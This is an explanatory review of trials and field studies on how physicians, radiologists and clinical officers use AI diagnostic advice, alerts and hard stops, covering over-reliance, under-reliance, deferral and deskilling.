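Physicians using AI in Qazi's trial closed about 70% of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI, while those in Goh's diagnosis trial closed about 10%. Physicians' ability to use good advice is therefore not fixed. Training might explain the difference, but so might the low scores of unaided physicians in Qazi's trial in Pakistan (43%), which left much more room for improvement. In Everett's trial too, physicians in both AI workflows outscored those using conventional resources but did not outscore the AI.

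### A diagnostic copilot in simulated consultations

In these trials, physicians read cases that somebody else had written up. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians had to obtain the information themselves. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients, which a language model played from a script. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and showed the physician a continually updated list of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The assistant used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a library of clinical guidelines, and had no access to the script. Physicians could ignore everything it displayed.

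After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was among them 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct 47.8% of the time without the assistant and 57.0% with it, a smaller gain that could be due to chance. The larger gain may include suggestions that physicians copied into second or third place without believing them. The unaided physicians also could not use the reference works and search engines they would normally use, so the trial compared the assistant with no aid at all.

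To look for over-reliance, Cusacovich and colleagues examined the consultations in which the assistant's suggestion was wrong. With the suggestion on the screen, 55.8% of physicians' leading diagnoses matched the error. When the assistant ran in the background and physicians never saw its suggestion, 38.8% matched. Qazi's trial of planted errors lacked this unaided comparison. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance, but its interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, which includes zero.

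The published counts allow a further calculation for the leading diagnosis, without adjustment:

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the assistant was right (*c*) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong (*w*) | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

These figures assume that a physician's diagnosis counted as correct if and only if it matched a correct suggestion or was correct despite a wrong one. On that assumption, correct suggestions helped about as much as wrong ones harmed, so the assistant would have to be right in slightly more than half of consultations to be worth using, and it was right in 62%. The numbers are small, and the assistant's errors depended partly on what each physician had asked.

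Exploratory results suggest that the assistant produced a gain of 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and did slight harm on the easiest. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that unaided physicians tended to miss. With 40 cases and 120 unaided consultations, each case's difficulty was judged from about three physicians' results. A case that two of them missed by chance would look hard, and physicians using the assistant would probably do better on it even if the assistant had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

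The trial also compared physicians, with and without assistance, to the assistant working alone. Neither comparison found a significant difference, so the trial does not establish that physicians and the assistant perform better together than either does alone. One of the three authors works at the company that makes the assistant, although the data and the analysis code are public.

### Results from older models

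None of the trials that compared physicians with AI alone tested a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the best second opinions of the eight models that Bokov and colleagues compared in 2026. Goh's trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the Qazi and copilot trials used GPT-4o, released in May 2024. By October 2026, GPT-4 was three and a half years old and GPT-4o almost two and a half. Everett's trial also used a version of GPT-4, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled ended in June 2023.

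The old scores are not a limit on what AI can contribute now. If newer models are right more often, assisted physicians should score higher than they did in 2024. But unless physicians also reject less of the right advice, the gap between their scores and the AI's will grow. Newer models might change that behaviour too, since physicians who have seen fewer errors may trust the advice more and check it less.

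### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Physicians can also fail to benefit from AI predictions they are shown. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with or without contextual information such as the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not raise their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' assessments.

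Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the answers they would have given if they had combined the evidence correctly, using Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both drew on the same image.

In an invented example, one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If the AI's probability already reflects everything she can see, as well as finer details she can't, her reading adds nothing and she should adopt the AI's probability.

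| AI's probability | Correct answer | If she treats the AI as independent | If she also gives it half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 11% | 11% | 33% | 41% |

When the AI's estimate is also 50%, she learns nothing new. But if she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by four again and becomes 80% sure. The tendency to underweight the AI partly corrects this mistake. When the AI's estimate is 11%, because some detail makes pneumonia less likely, treating the estimate as independent and underweighting it both leave her too close to her first impression.

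More forceful advice might correct the underweighting, but neither forceful nor softer advice would show a radiologist how much of the AI's evidence she has already counted. The right weight is harder to work out in practice than in the example, because a real radiologist who knows the patient's history has something to add.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best arrangement gives each case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. Computer scientists call a version of this deferral: the AI decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the others to a person. If the AI decides a share *s* of the cases with accuracy *aₛ*, and clinicians decide the rest with accuracy *h*, overall accuracy is:

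*s*·*aₛ* + (1 − *s*)·*h*

When the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to clinicians, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone whenever the clinicians are better than the AI at the cases they receive. Clinicians don't have to judge whether the AI's advice is right, which is the step where assisted clinicians lose accuracy.

Suppose the sepsis AI that is right 90% of the time decides the 80% of cases in which it is most confident, and doctors decide the rest unaided. If the AI is right in 98% of the cases it decides, it would be right in only 58% of the rest. Doctors would be right in about 72% of those, if their accuracy follows the same pattern as before. Overall accuracy would be 92.7%, compared with 90.0% for the AI alone and 86.8% for doctors who received a directive in every case. Doctors would also decide only one case in five.

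The benefit depends on how well the AI's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. If the AI decided 70% of cases and was right in 97% of them, the same calculation would give 90.3%, hardly better than the AI alone. A model that is confident but wrong about unusual patients would decide those cases itself instead of passing them to a clinician.

An article published in *JAMA* in August 2026 makes a similar argument about physicians' supervision of AI. According to epocrates, it argues that clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model, and that regular use of AI may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Aversion to algorithms appeared in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and was strongest among highly expert decision-makers. That would fit Küper's experienced dermatologists, who ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. Medical Economics contrasts this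 argument with the American College of Physicians' position that AI should complement physicians' decision making and not replace it.

Direct evidence for dividing the work is scarce. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those combinations outperformed the better of the two alone by an average *g* of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. These experiments divided tasks into parts, not patients between a doctor and an AI. Breast screening has gone further in practice by letting AI decide which mammograms need a second radiologist.

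Clinicians and AI can also assess a case independently and have their answers combined. Researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately, and the mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and AI making systematically different errors. When the models failed, physicians often had the right diagnosis. In the usual arrangement, some of those physicians would have seen the AI's wrong answer first and adopted it. The study covered only diagnosis from written vignettes. A hospital using this method would have to pay for several independent opinions on each patient.

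Clinicians can sometimes improve on the AI when both work on the same case. The sepsis physicians who adapted an AI's poor recommendations made better decisions than the AI alone. That fits Vaccaro's pattern, since the AI was weaker than the physicians. Strictly dividing cases between physicians and AI would give up some of the best plans, which were neither the physician's first idea nor the AI's.

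### What AI-alone scores leave out

Most of the evidence that AI does better alone comes from vignettes, which give the physician and the AI the same text. On a ward, the doctor can also see the patient and ask more questions. Agarwal's result suggests that this extra information matters, since the clinical history improved radiologists' assessments whereas AI predictions did not. A trial that withholds it removes one of the main reasons for keeping a clinician. Developers could give an AI more of this information, but somebody has to collect it first. Even the "standalone" AI in the copilot trial depended on a physician to question and examine the patient.

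Vignettes also make the AI's task easier. Whoever writes one has already picked out the relevant findings, removed the contradictions and chosen a patient whose diagnosis was eventually established. Bokov and colleagues used published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and acknowledge that these may have been in the models' training data. Even with these cases, the models were better at listing possible diagnoses than at reaching a conclusion. One of the eight models graded all the reports, including its own, and gave 80.9% of them full marks for the list of possible diagnoses. For the final conclusion, 62.8% of its scores were in the lower half of the scale.

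Language models score lower on hospital records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven of them on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, where 25 emergency physicians had judged how urgently each patient needed care. The two best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level of urgency as the physicians 61.7% of the time. The physicians' judgments served as the standard, and some were presumably mistaken, so this figure doesn't show how often the models were wrong. The physicians had also seen the patients, while the models had only the records. Even so, a hospital could not use a score of 92% on six vignettes to estimate how an AI would do in its emergency department.

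These objections cast more doubt on the claim that AI alone is already better than on the reasoning about what to do if it is. A hospital could test the claim on its own patients by recording what clinicians decide without AI and what the AI would have decided, then comparing both with what the patients turned out to have.

Accuracy may still be the wrong basis for dividing cases, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of a certain kind of case and clinicians in 12%, but the AI's errors do three times as much harm on average, perhaps because it sometimes misses a fatal condition that any doctor would notice. The expected harm is then 3 × 5 = 15 for the AI and 12 for the clinicians, so the hospital should leave those cases with clinicians, or let the AI decide only where a mistake is easy to reverse. Dividing cases by accuracy also ignores time. *Large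 Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which teams of people and AI screened cancer patients' records for trial eligibility. The teams were no more accurate than people who read the charts by hand, but they were much faster. A hospital short of staff might reasonably choose such a system without any gain in accuracy.

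## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far used invented or past cases, so the answers did not affect patients' health. Clinicians at work see the same kind of advice for months, amid other patients and alarms, and may come to ignore it or depend on it. Studies of systems in use can detect these changes, and some also record patient outcomes. Few compare two forms of advice, so most of their evidence about suggestions and directives is indirect.

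### A nearly hard stop on a dangerous drug combination

The clearest test of a binding directive was a randomised trial of a computer alert that used a fixed rule rather than AI. Brian Strom and colleagues ran the trial between August 2006 and February 2007 and published it in 2010. The alert was designed to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

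Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked, describes the alert as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual arrangement.

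The university's review board for research on people stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the nearly hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

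Some patients, including some people with HIV, need both drugs. For them the alert's advice was wrong, and the block made it hard to override. The trial's main measure counted a dropped order as a success even when the patient needed the drug, so it could not reveal this problem. The nearly hard stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate. Whether this did more good than harm depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, which a count of orders does not measure.

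The trial also compared the hard stop with the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist contacts the doctor, rather than with a soft stop. The pharmacist may take longer than ten minutes to reach the doctor, so the short time limit could have made the usual arrangement look less effective than it was.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians often override alerts that are easy to dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, which mostly follow fixed rules. Even so, almost all of the 69 studies in the review reported that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that looked at patients' outcomes reported a benefit. In one exception, surgical infections increased after the introduction of an alert intended to shorten preventive antibiotic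 treatment in heart surgery.

A high override rate does not necessarily indicate under-reliance. Suppose a hospital's system issues 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 concern a real danger. Doctors who follow those 100 and override the rest have judged every alert correctly, with an override rate of 90%. If they instead stop reading the alerts and dismiss 90% of each kind, the rate is the same, but they avert only ten of the 100 dangers. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* therefore examines the reasons for overrides as well as their number. A hospital that knows these reasons can turn some hard alerts into soft ones and switch off those with little clinical value.

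Hard stops prevent clinicians from dismissing alerts out of habit, but clinicians may tolerate only a few. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of hard stops. TechTarget reports that two of these studies found that clinicians accepted hard stops well, which one study attributed to the alerts being infrequent. Powers and colleagues conclude that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing with users and checks for harm.

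That makes hard stops difficult to extend to AI. A hospital can reserve them for a few drug combinations whose exceptions it knows. An AI that reviews every diagnosis and prescription would have far more opportunities to block something, and nobody could list its mistakes in advance. If it reviewed 1,000 orders a day, blocked 5% of them and was wrong about one block in ten, five patients a day would have to wait for treatment they needed.

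### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in a national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading supported by an AI called Transpara, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI therefore replaced the second human reading for most women.

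The AI also gave radiologists decision support as they read mammograms. Its output was a descriptive flag, and the radiologists still decided which women to recall. But the AI did more than advise, because its score also determined how many people read each mammogram.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not increase significantly. If workload means the number of readings, the average mammogram had about 1.1 readings instead of two. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez describes, the difference was smaller (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

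Some cancers found by screening would never have caused illness, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's latest results therefore concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse. The share of all cancers that screening detected was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

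The interval cancers also provide evidence about automation bias. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, radiologists missed many more cancers when an AI wrongly indicated there were none. The same mistake could have happened on a large scale in MASAI, because only one radiologist read each mammogram with a low score. If false reassurance had caused many additional misses, interval cancers should have become more common, and they did not. Some radiologists may still have read less carefully when they saw a low score, but any cancers they missed as a result did not outweigh the ones that AI support helped them find.

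The risk remains, because a low score does not reliably rule out cancer. *Performance across different versions* tested two versions of the AI on mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme, and each gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 55%. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. The newer version should therefore send more of these cancers to two radiologists, but it is no better at picking out the cancers that radiologists miss.

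MASAI changed the number of readers and the information they saw at the same time, so it cannot show how much the flags contributed. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A high AI score sent the mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading, so AI can evidently improve screening without influencing a radiologist's first opinion.

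### Graded alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review what the clinician types into the patient's record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three levels of response:

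- A green tick means that the AI has found no problem.
- A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- A red alert appears over the record, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

Each response includes a reason and an action to consider, so a red alert makes a single recommendation. The alert is a soft stop because the clinician can acknowledge it and change nothing. AI Consult follows the AI-second order, because it responds to decisions the clinician has already entered.

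Penda took months to settle the details. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tried running the automatic version as patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the advice came too late, because clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. There were also so many red alerts about incomplete medical histories that clinicians might start ignoring all red alerts, so Penda relaxed the threshold for incomplete histories.

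Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, and the study compared almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. The table separates the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the software, from the main period of about seven weeks. The last two columns are inferred from the published reductions.

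| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | about 28% | about 19% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | about 57% | about 49% |

The reductions for diagnosis and treatment in the first month could be due to chance. During that month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many of the problems uncorrected as clinicians who saw no alerts. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits in each group ended with at least one red alert unresolved. Penda could measure this in the second group because the AI also ran in the background there, without showing its output.

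Penda then began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues explained the software and showed cases in which it had helped, and managers told clinicians how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The alerts had the same form as before, so an employer can evidently make a suggestion more binding by giving clinicians a social reason to act on it. Coaching may not explain the whole improvement, since Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month.

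Managers who reward clinicians for resolving red alerts need to be sure that the alerts are right, and Korom and colleagues provide some evidence on this. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red response about the diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended with yellow and 20.5% of those that ended with green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1%, 54.0% and 33.6%. The colours were therefore a useful guide to errors in diagnosis and treatment, but no guide at all to errors in investigations. Even when the final response was green, about one diagnosis in five and one treatment in three contained an error, which a clinician who stopped checking at green would miss.

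The panel judged only what clinicians had written. An alert that prompts someone to record a patient's symptoms improves the record even if the care stays the same, which may explain why history-taking improved most. Better record-keeping is a less convincing explanation for the treatment results, because clinicians with AI Consult also prescribed the wrong medicine less often. Pairs of physicians who assessed the same visit agreed only moderately about whether it contained an error. Such random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the benefit.

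OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the panel and employed several of the authors. When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

A second study at Penda followed up almost all the patients it enrolled. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The alerts used the same three colours. Clinical officers could accept, change or disregard the advice, and the researchers added no incentives to follow it.

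The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing whether the clinical officer had used AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

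After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment could reverse the result because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. If its patients were more likely to return for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison would make AI look worse than it was. A result that changes direction with adjustment calls for caution, and both the raw and adjusted results are compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

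Clinical officers with AI kept better records. An expert review of 2,000 visits found higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) with AI. Better decisions in the records may not reduce treatment failures, particularly when 98% of patients avoid failure anyway. Many infections clear up whatever the treatment, and some harm from a wrong treatment takes longer than two weeks to appear. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the AI's advice added little time.

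Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they disregarded at least part of it in at least 723 of the 918 cases where it was rated safe and appropriate. Even if they had followed the advice in all 42 unsafe or inappropriate cases, under-reliance would have been far more common than over-reliance. The experts considered the clinical officers' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

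These figures are very different from those in the experiments with planted errors, where a quarter to a half of the advice was wrong. They resemble the results for the German dermatologists, who also ignored most good advice. The wording of the red alerts already left clinicians free to refuse, and they mostly used that freedom to ignore good advice, so softer wording would probably have made matters worse in these clinics. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, since a clinical officer may have known that a patient could not pay for a recommended test. However, 42 unsafe recommendations in 1,000 are still too many to justify a hard stop.

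Neither Penda study shows what would happen in a hospital with more specialised staff, and the evidence from other primary care clinics does not settle the question. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) searched for evaluations published between 2011 and 2025 and described the effects on clinical decisions and patients' outcomes as uncertain.

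### Colonoscopies without AI after months of using it

Repeated use of AI can also change what clinicians are able to do without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the video with descriptive flags.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using an AI that marks possible polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so lack of training is an unlikely explanation. They may have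 become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed between the periods in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures, so a change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

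Penda's results suggest that clinicians can also learn from an AI's advice. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the AI's first response on at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without access. Clinicians with AI Consult were evidently learning to avoid red alerts. But they still had the AI to check their work, and some may have learned mainly to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Measuring their performance after they lost access would show whether their own skills had improved. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode skills, and call for research into which designs encourage clinicians to reason for themselves.

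The colonoscopy AI pointed to growths while the doctor was still searching, whereas AI Consult responded, with a reason, after the clinician had entered a decision. This difference might matter because the second arrangement gives clinicians more practice and lets them learn what they got wrong. Those benefits would be a good reason to prefer AI-second workflows even if accuracy was no different at first, but comparing Polish colonoscopies with Kenyan consultations cannot establish them.

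### Trials that randomised the form of an alert

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested two forms of a fixed-rule alert in routine care. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Some clinicians had to respond to it, while others saw a passive commercial version. The version that required a response did no better. Making an alert modestly harder to refuse may therefore achieve little, although the nearly hard stop in Strom's other trial had a large effect.

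In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), Colin Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested two ways of showing doctors the results of a model that predicts suicide risk from health records. When the model identified a neurology clinic patient as being at risk, they randomly assigned the visit to either an alert that interrupted the doctor or a passive display in the patient's record. Doctors decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits with the interruptive alert and 4% with the passive display.

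That is a much larger difference than any of the vignette experiments found between forms of advice, perhaps because a doctor in a busy clinic can overlook a passive display. But the trial measured how often doctors acted, not how often they were right to act. It also tested the effect of interruption rather than wording, and frequent interruptions might lose their effect as clinicians tire of them. The Utrecht studies of nausea after surgery compared a prediction alone with a recommended treatment in real patients, but tested them in separate periods.

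Neither Walsh's trial nor the studies of MASAI and AI Consult compared joint accuracy under suggestions and directives from the same AI. Penda's software would make such a trial fairly easy because its AI can run without showing its output. Researchers could record the AI's advice for every visit and randomly assign clinicians to see a description of the problem, a recommended action or nothing. An expert panel could then judge the advice and the clinicians' final decisions, which would let researchers estimate *c* and *w* from errors the AI actually made. If the trial ran for a year and ended with a month without AI, it could also show which form of advice clinicians learn to ignore and which form leaves them less able to work alone.
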